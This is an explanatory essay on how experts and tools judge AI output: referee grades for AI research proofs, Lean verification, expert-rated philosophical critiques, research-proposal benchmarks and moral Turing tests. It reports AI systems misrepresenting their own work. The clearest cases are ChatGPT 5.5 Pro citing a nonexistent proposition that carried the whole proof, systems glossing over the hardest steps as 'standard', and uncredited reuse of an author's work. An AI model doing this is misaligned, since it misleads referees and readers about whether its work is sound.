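The first two grades counted as a pass. Some referees found the line between minor and major revisions unclear, so the organisers told them that a gap called for only minor revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to review the correction. The organisers also said that a correct and comprehensible solution should never get less than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

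| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation used a different approach from the human proof, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

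*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reprints the referees' 100 individual grades. Only one of the 39 solutions received both passing and failing grades. Of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same solution, 81 agreed on whether it passed. Since 44 of the 100 grades were passes, that gives a kappa of about 0.95, compared with about 0.80 for the contest proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. The pairs gave the same grade, out of four possible grades, 82% of the time.

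Even the one split among the referees may not have been about mathematics. UCLA's solution to a topology problem got two grades of "minor revisions" and one of "major revisions". Its arguments were correct, but the referees agreed that it was not fit to publish because it was far too long and kept using "admissible" without defining it.

Such high agreement should be discounted somewhat, partly because many of the failed solutions were easy to reject. Two of Momus's solutions tried to prove false statements, and several submissions admitted that they were only partial. The referees were also less independent than two strangers reviewing for a journal, since they worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to make their own judgements. Their reports compare the solutions with the problem authors' own proofs, which could lead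 two referees to the same verdict.

If the referees' errors were independent, the agreement formula would give each referee an error rate of about 1%. Such a low rate is hard to believe for people who each wrote about three reports at a short meeting.

IMProofBench, a private set of research-level proof questions, reports lower agreement. In its reliability check on 18 questions, 56.2% of 144 paired judgements matched exactly, with a kappa of 0.40. The most comparable figure is First Proof's 82%, which also counts exact grades. Abouzaid and colleagues note that IMProofBench still needs human experts to verify the answers fully.

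The benchmark paper responds that the regular graders know their own questions better, so the official grades should be more reliable than the kappa suggests. This is plausible, because someone who has spent months on a question knows where wrong proofs of it usually fail. But it also implies that a mathematician without that experience often gives a different grade, and journal referees usually lack it too.

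### Careful where it is easy

The June referees repeatedly faulted the AI systems for proving routine steps in meticulous detail while passing over the hardest one, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One otherwise correct solution explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Another, on tropical geometry, discussed easy material at length but covered the crucial step in a single vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books and papers.

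This pattern can mislead anyone who checks a proof by testing steps at random. They will mostly pick careful steps, and each one that holds up makes the rest look safer.

Invented or misread citations are harder to catch, because a proof can look complete to a referee who hasn't checked them. For a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such statement. Everything after the quotation followed trivially from it, so a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

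On the heat equation problem, the same system cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere. The result holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

Sometimes the experts couldn't decide whether the missing claim was true. ProofCouncil's solution in tropical geometry relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a long time on the claim, concluded that it was probably true, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. Two recommended major revisions, one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the solution. The harness's own critic model had accepted the solution, as Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil*.

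All three referees approved UCLA's proof in lattice theory, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult. If any of the June approvals are wrong, proofs like this one are likely candidates.

### Separate scores and negative marks in October

A pass in June was little evidence of good scholarship. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Two of them even reused his labels for points without citing the paper, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. All three passed because the organisers' rule put correctness first.

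First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) therefore had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. According to the project's press release (First Proof, 2026), the organisers introduced negative scores to give systems a reason to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

In June, the system lost nothing by submitting a hopeless attempt, but referees still had to read it. More than half of the 100 grades were for work that failed. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

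Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system whose proof has probability *p* of being correct can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from submitting it, which is positive only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. A system can do well under this rule only if it can judge its own proofs.

The five systems tested in October had these results:

| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
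|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, so negative marking was evidently not enough to make it decline those problems.

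Scores for citations and exposition were lower than those for correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra and seven of the ten by ProofCouncil. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. A single overall mark would have hidden the fact that a system can usually be right and still write proofs that other mathematicians find hard to read.

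First Proof counts ProofCouncil's nine solutions as two more than in the previous round, which implies an earlier total of seven, but only six passed in the June report. The seventh may be the problem ProofCouncil lost to technical errors, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved. The problems were new each time, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress.

### What a proof checker checks

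Lean checks proofs by computer, so the check doesn't depend on a reader's patience. To prove a theorem in Lean, somebody first writes the statement in Lean's formal language. The proof usually consists of short commands called *tactics*, such as using induction or rewriting an expression with a known equation. Lean expands these into a complete formal derivation, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the derivation against the rules of Lean's logic.

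It doesn't matter if the tactics are badly written or come from an AI system that nobody trusts, because acceptance depends on the kernel's check of what they produce (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics). The flawed proof about four consecutive numbers in the previous section would fail this check, because the step introduced with "clearly" relies on a false rule. Gaps like those in the June solutions would also have stopped the derivation, however many papers the author cited.

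People still have to check what the proof assumes. Every proof starts from *axioms*, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. But an author can declare more, including the claim that is hard to prove. An author can also leave a placeholder where a proof should be, and the file will still compile. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* therefore uses different labels for files that only compile and files that have also passed checks for placeholders. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so checking them is quick.

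Checking that a formal statement means what was intended takes more judgement than checking its proof. Kevin Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem was only two lines long, but it was false because it didn't exclude zero. The same trouble arises in ordinary prose. When Schmitt and colleagues sent ProofCouncil's solutions to the researchers who had supplied the problems, two of the 21 who replied said that it had solved an easier problem than the one they had asked. A kernel would have accepted a correct proof of either easier problem.

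Large releases create a backlog of proofs to check. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results in OpenAI's October papers a few days after their release. Of these, 42% had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining results, more than 200, still depended on readers to check them.

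### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that work remains even after a proof has been checked successfully. On 20 November 2026 he released 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note that doesn't contain the proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof, beginning with whether the formal statement says what it is supposed to say. In their joint statement certifying the result on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities said that the proof met all four. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), an unrefereed history of proof-checking by a forensic psychiatrist, describes the checks in more detail. Volunteers compiled the code and listed the axioms behind the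 proof's five final theorems to make sure that it assumed nothing improper. Two of the independent checkers that accepted the proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in Lean itself. A faulty kernel might accept an invalid step, but separately written programs are less likely to share the fault.

The code proved a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that experts had examined years before. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known family, have real part ½. The function grows without limit near 1 and has no value there. But Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition gave it a value at 1 that nobody had deliberately chosen. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the formal hypothesis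 depended on this value. If it had been zero, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real Riemann hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, checked what the result meant in another way. He used equivalences that others had formalised separately to connect it to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that don't involve zeros. Someone who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can inspect those simpler statements instead.

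Within five days a rewrite had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and separate checks under six kernels also confirmed the proof. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before any of them could fully explain why. An early guide ran to 265 pages and reduced the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it did not prove.

### Where journal refereeing falls short

A referee's approval has always been weaker evidence that a proof is correct than acceptance by a proof checker's kernel. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, one of several critics Fukui quotes, wrote that many papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. In Christian Greiffenhagen's interviews, editors of leading journals said they judge a paper's importance first, from quick opinions, and its correctness later, without any guarantee. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky found years after publication that a key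 lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He thought such errors survive because nobody checks the hard technical arguments of an author they trust.

Referees also can't always check long proofs in full. Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture combined some 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain of the proof. They couldn't check all the computations, and the journal published the main paper with that caveat. The later formal proof made the caveat unnecessary.

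But referees can find serious errors when they have the right expertise and enough motivation. Nick Katz's questions exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor then repaired. Katz was checking one of the most important results in decades while other mathematicians watched, and few papers get that much attention.

A referee and a proof checker reached the same verdict in different ways on Fukui's attempt at a famous problem, which asks for a 3 × 3 magic square made of nine different square numbers. Fukui submitted a long proof that none exists. The referee wrote that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain a subtle mistake, and recommended formalising the argument in Lean without looking for the mistake in Fukui's proof.

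Fukui formalized the proof with AI coding agents, and the early cases passed. The general step relied on an expression not being the square of a polynomial, but the argument needed the expression never to take a square *value*. The first condition does not imply the second. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, which is a square, when *t* is 0. To continue, Fukui had to state the missing claim as an explicit assumption, and then saw that the manuscript never proved it. The reviewer had judged the paper by the record of similar papers, whereas formalizing the proof exposed the specific gap and would have done so for any author.

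Fukui concludes from the Riemann case that once mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, they no longer need peer review to determine whether a proof establishes it. This seems right for famous problems already formally stated in a public library. It applies less well to ordinary research, where authors typically write the formal statement along with the proof and may choose one that is too weak, so someone still has to compare the statement with the paper.

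Referees also judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether other people will be able to use it, none of which affects whether the proof is valid. A kernel would have accepted the uncredited Möbius proofs, and it could not have shown that ProofCouncil's heat-equation argument was new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) makes the general point that current mathematical AI systems verify correctness but not novelty.

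### Arguments that won't go into Lean

Some mathematical questions have no formal statement that captures what the asker wants. One June problem asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural family of objects that the numbers count. Three systems gave three different correct answers. The referees found two of them slightly unnatural. They thought the third was the nicest of the submissions but more contrived than the human answer. Lean could confirm that each family has the right size, but it cannot test whether a family explains anything.

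Another problem was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The people who posed it had proved the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to ⅓. ProofCouncil proved it for two infinite families of values and found counterexamples for nearly all values above ⅓. A proof checker could have verified each of those results, but the referees had to decide whether the results together were a satisfactory answer, and all three passed the solution.

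Outside mathematics, the difficulty usually lies in the premises. Whether a treatment works depends on patients and measurements, and rerunning the statistics on a computer doesn't show whether the researchers measured the right thing. The earlier question about a friend's small tax fraud has the same difficulty. "Anyone who knows of a fraud ought to report it; you know of one; so you ought to report it" is a valid argument that Lean could easily verify, but a reader who rejects the conclusion will deny the first premise.

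## Experts rating arguments on questions with no answer key

People who disagree about whether to report a friend's tax fraud can still agree on how good an objection is. If the claim is that anyone who knows of a fraud ought to report it, both may think that "the friend would be upset" is a poor objection and that asking whether the duty covers trivial sums is a better one.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), released in July 2026, deals with *conceptual* questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about the answer can often agree on how good an argument is, especially when they see it in context. They propose using this agreement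 to test models as judges.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that it is wrong about cases where killing one person would save several, or that it breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with them. But if she has limited her claim to finite cases, the second is nearly irrelevant, and a reader can see that without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

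### Seven ratings for each critique

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 position texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The position texts come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1, taking about 5 to 15 minutes per critique when the texts were short.

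| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
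| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

The same critique can get very different scores on each measure. A critique that only nitpicks can be entirely correct and still score very low for centrality. If a critique makes one decisive argument and nine bad ones, it still scores high for strength but loses points for correctness. "Most philosophers think this is false" gets no points for strength, because it gives no reason that bears on the question itself.

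Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion by which a critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. Suppose the position is that Z follows from either X or Y, that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a drop of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of ⅓. A critique that only halves the probability of X has a strength of ½. The product is ⅙, which matches the drop in Z from 75% to 62.5%.

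Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a common ambiguity about what a critique targets. Approval voting, for example, lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. A critic might show that it violates some criterion and call that criterion essential when it is unimportant. Raters who think the target is approval voting itself will call the critique central but weak, while those who think the target is the claim that approval voting meets the criterion will call it strong but not central. Two experts did something similar with a real critique of approval voting. One gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and the other gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the experts agreed almost exactly on how much damage the critique did. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare judges.

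### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a conclusion about what *ought* to be from premises that only describe what *is*. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique accepts that the argument is valid but objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise does contain the word, but it only reports what somebody believes, so a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it without contradiction.

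Another critique objects that the second premise is a moral claim, although it looks like a description. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. The critique fails because the premise describes a belief. The model wrote that the premise describes a belief, but then concluded that the belief's content covertly introduced the "ought". This was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, though Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of mistake, a wrong verdict after very little thought, as fairly typical.

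Both critiques say that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", so a judge who checked only their conclusions would have given them the same score. The experts' near-perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks because this question has a kind of test that few disputes about utilitarianism have. Asking whether someone who denies all obligations could accept a premise more or less settles the question, much as a counterexample settles a step in a proof.

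### How closely the experts agreed

To find out how reliable the ratings were, four experts each rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth expert rated the first 43 critiques, and a sixth rated the first 23. All six worked alone at first. They then discussed their differences and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and continuing the discussion in writing.

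Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings lay from the group's average after the discussion. A distance of 0 means identical ratings. The difference in overall scores makes up half of the distance, and differences in the other scores usually make up the rest.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
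| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5 because each expert's own ratings count toward the average. In a group of four, an expert who never changes a score is a quarter closer to the group's average than to the average of the other three. Correcting for this could raise the experts' first figures to as much as 0.108 to 0.169, which would put the expert furthest from the others about level with the model.

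Ratings from the rest of the dataset avoid this problem. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other experts were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, at 0.151 and 0.159. So the experts agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them, but by less than the table suggests.

### What they disagreed about

The experts disagreed most often about what a text meant. They debated what one blog post concluded, even though its author, Oesterheld, was one of the project's raters. A critique of one of the post's early assumptions was either central or irrelevant, depending on that conclusion.

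Vague critiques caused similar trouble. A vague critique may remind an expert of a good objection, and the expert then has to decide whether the critique made it. This came up particularly with critiques by language models, which sometimes made a correct point and then explained it incorrectly.

Experts also had to decide how much outside knowledge to use when rating a text. For example, one position compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the theory that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that theory attractive, but philosophers know strong objections to it. An expert who takes those objections into account will give the critique a lower score than one who judges it on first impressions.

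Other disagreements were about how much detail a refutation needs, or whether a line of argument was right. Large differences in correctness ratings often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of the statements were true, and these differences were easy to settle. Differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the strength scale sometimes had no identifiable cause.

Cooper and colleagues say the disputes over background knowledge support their view that context makes arguments easier to judge. That seems right for the embryo case, where a fuller position text could have said which objections to take for granted. But they inferred this from the raters' difficulties. A direct test would give some experts a critique with its context and others the same critique without it, then compare how often the experts within each group agreed.

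### Agreement without truth

Seven hours of discussion can make raters agree more whether or not their ratings become more accurate. Suppose four raters give a critique 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If each moves halfway towards the average out of politeness, their mean distance from it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although nobody has learned anything. If a confident speaker talks the others into a mistake, all four may end up giving the same wrong rating.

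As precautions against conformity, Cooper and colleagues didn't let raters see each other's scores at first, and kept the original scores in the dataset alongside the revised ones. They told raters to revise a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, never just because others disagreed. Three large disagreements remained after the meetings, so the pressure to conform can't have been overwhelming.

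The most useful evidence comes from Cooper, who rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's. Her first ratings lay 0.123 from the eventual average, and the rechecked ones lay only 0.077 from it. Most of her movement towards the consensus therefore happened before there was a consensus to conform to. She could look at the best models' verdicts while rechecking, but felt that they added little to the benefit of reading the texts again. (The others may also have moved towards her in the meetings, which would make her rechecked ratings look better than they were.)

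Two of the unresolved cases show the kind of disagreement that remained after discussion. In one, the position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it's odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, and it compares them to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. The published overall scores for this critique range from 0.35 to 0.78. The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and there was little more anyone could say about it.

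The other case concerns a proposal to mix ethnic groups across all residential districts, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique is that this ignores people's right to choose where they live. Raters' scores for the critique range from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken that loss of choice into account.

### A small circle of raters

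The proposal is that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions, but the test measures only the raters' agreement about arguments, not their agreement about conclusions. The closest thing to direct support is a single critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

The raters were also a close-knit group. Four of the six co-wrote the paper, and they share an interest in subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. Any intuitions that all six share would not show up as disagreement. Cooper and colleagues admit that their ratings of thought experiments reflect their own intuitions, and that people's intuitions often match the conclusions they already accept. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but they say other raters might have produced a different result.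 A group made up of utilitarians and their religious critics, for example, would be a harder test.

Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Those totals imply that more than half of the critiques have only one rating, nearly always Cooper's. A model's score on those critiques therefore measures how well it predicts one careful philosopher's ratings.

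Writing style may also have affected the ratings. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often recognise a language model's prose. Most of the model-written critiques were weak, and nearly all the long critiques by the researchers were strong, so a judge could do well by marking down anything that sounded like AI. The experts could have done this without realising it, much as mathematicians judge a proof differently when they think a student wrote it.

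*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* partly tests whether models take this shortcut. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' ratings. Before training, it made the opposite mistake. Among critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, it rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one after the researchers had the critiques reworded.

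This makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised the wording. It could still have learned to recognise the kinds of objection that language models tend to raise, which rewriting would not change. The 29% may also be inflated, because the dataset's makers deliberately included some model-written critiques that other model judges had overrated. None of this tests the experts, which would require rewriting the critiques before the experts rated them.

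### Newer models

In their original paper, Cooper and colleagues also scored models on how they ranked critiques of the same position. The loss for ranking two critiques in the wrong order is the difference between the expert's two scores, so swapping a 0.9 and a 0.1 adds far more loss than swapping a 0.45 and a 0.43. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Versions of models that "think" at length before answering did no better overall than versions that didn't. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of thinking mainly from mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to this task.

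Models have improved since then. In a small evaluation for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050 when it reasoned step by step and 0.065 when it gave a rating immediately. Qwen 3.6-27B started at about 0.11 on one set of held-out critiques, and its loss fell to 0.053 after longer training on 262 rated critiques. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different selections of critiques. Still, a few hundred ratings evidently taught a fairly small model a good deal about what the experts like.

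The dataset is now called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A judge who rated everything somewhat too generously could still score well if their ratings rose and fell with the experts'. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 rather than 100. That estimate allows for inconsistency between raters but not for opinions they all share.

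In August 2026 the best models were still well below 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to get close to that score about a year later. LMCA makes up 60% of a wider index, which also tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent and whether it can work through decision theory problems. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on that index, 73.6, and the estimated maximum is about 91.

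### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research to do also has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the pairs held separate discussions, Baig and colleagues could check whether discussion brings people closer to those who took no part in it, which Cooper's group could not. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time.

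| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, talking to a colleague made no clear difference to how often researchers agreed with two other colleagues, and if anything agreement fell slightly. Baig and colleagues stress the rise from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for confident ones afterwards. But discussion seems to have helped only when the researchers were confident. Agreement on confident preferences rose by nine points, which could be chance, since the two figures rest on 76 and 65 comparisons.

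A language model classified the reasons for disagreement using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. Discussion can fix these problems. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work on other models, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Carrying out the research might settle the differences in expectations, but it wouldn't settle how much novelty matters.

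For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart after discussion, and they used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and in most of them the two proposals were for different questions. The confident researcher's preference became the label, and "accuracy" means matching it.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do by randomly picking one score for each proposal from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, then checking which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, this matched the label 77% of the time. The figure was 83% for the only 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals. The team thinks 77% is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. It could also be too high, since they chose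 their filters partly by seeing which ones raised agreement in the same data. The estimate applies to unusually clear cases, and researchers choosing between two typical proposals for the same question agreed only slightly more often than chance.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and probably by more because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. Almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing.

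Many of Fable 5's errors came from a few pairs. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with proposals for different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where guessing would have got nine. The researchers had been told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question. The models were given the same instructions but still seem to have favoured the proposal that answered it better. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. So part of the gap between the models and the experts comes from interpreting the task differently, much like the disputes among Cooper's raters.

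The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Opus 5 also led Cooper's index of conceptual reasoning the same month. Its poor result here is surprising if the labels measure research quality, although with only 92 pairs, some of it may be bad luck.

The labels may be part of the problem. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to useful results, so when an expert and a model disagreed, nobody knew which was right.

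Models do much better at a related task where researchers can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, which a separate coding agent then carried out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments on a fixed problem is different from choosing which problem to work on, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the August test. Still, a model may do well when measured by results even if it does poorly when measured against experts' opinions.

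## How people rate AI moral reasoning

In most studies of AI moral reasoning, researchers show short answers to ordinary readers and ask how good the answers seem. This is similar to everyday use, where someone who asks a chatbot about a friend's tax fraud probably reads the reply once and decides what to do. Cooper and colleagues' raters, by contrast, spent up to 15 minutes on a single objection.

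In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*. A computer passes Alan Turing's original test if people who question it can't tell its answers from a person's. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality, so nobody has to settle first which ethical theory is correct. But a machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, because judges could then tell it wasn't a person. Allen and his co-authors therefore suggested a *comparative* test, in which judges say whose answers are more moral instead of guessing who wrote them. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person, so the result depends heavily on which person it is compared with.

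### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of both tests with 286 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were moral offences, such as shooting a dog, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from an introductory philosophy class of 68.

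At first participants didn't know that AI was involved, and only seven guessed. They favored GPT-4 over the students on seven of the ten questions about quality, including which author seemed more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous. There was no clear difference on compassion, emotion or bias. On average, participants chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student, but as more virtuous in only about one more. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, though it was compared with beginners who wrote a few sentences each.

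The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants identified it about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped participants identify them, but the data fit this poorly. Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral offences, yet recognised it slightly more often on the breaches of convention. Word choice and length are likelier clues, each mentioned by 70% of participants. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, even though the researchers had told it to be brief. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, also attributes the high ratings to style.

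One pair of passages is about a man who holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both call this wrong because of what it does to the victim, and both criticise the motive. The student adds that the victim was "hard-working", which nothing in the story supports. GPT-4 mentions the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and "a cycle of addiction and harm". Its passage sounds more like an ethics textbook, but someone who wondered why robbery is wrong would learn about as much from either.

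### A newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the advantage as slight, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that raters saw no significant difference in nuance. The preprint's title also described GPT-4o as outperforming the ethicist, but the published title claims only that a model rivals him in perceived expertise.

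GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this by using the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. In a 2023 pilot study, readers who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's advice as the more useful 57% of the time.

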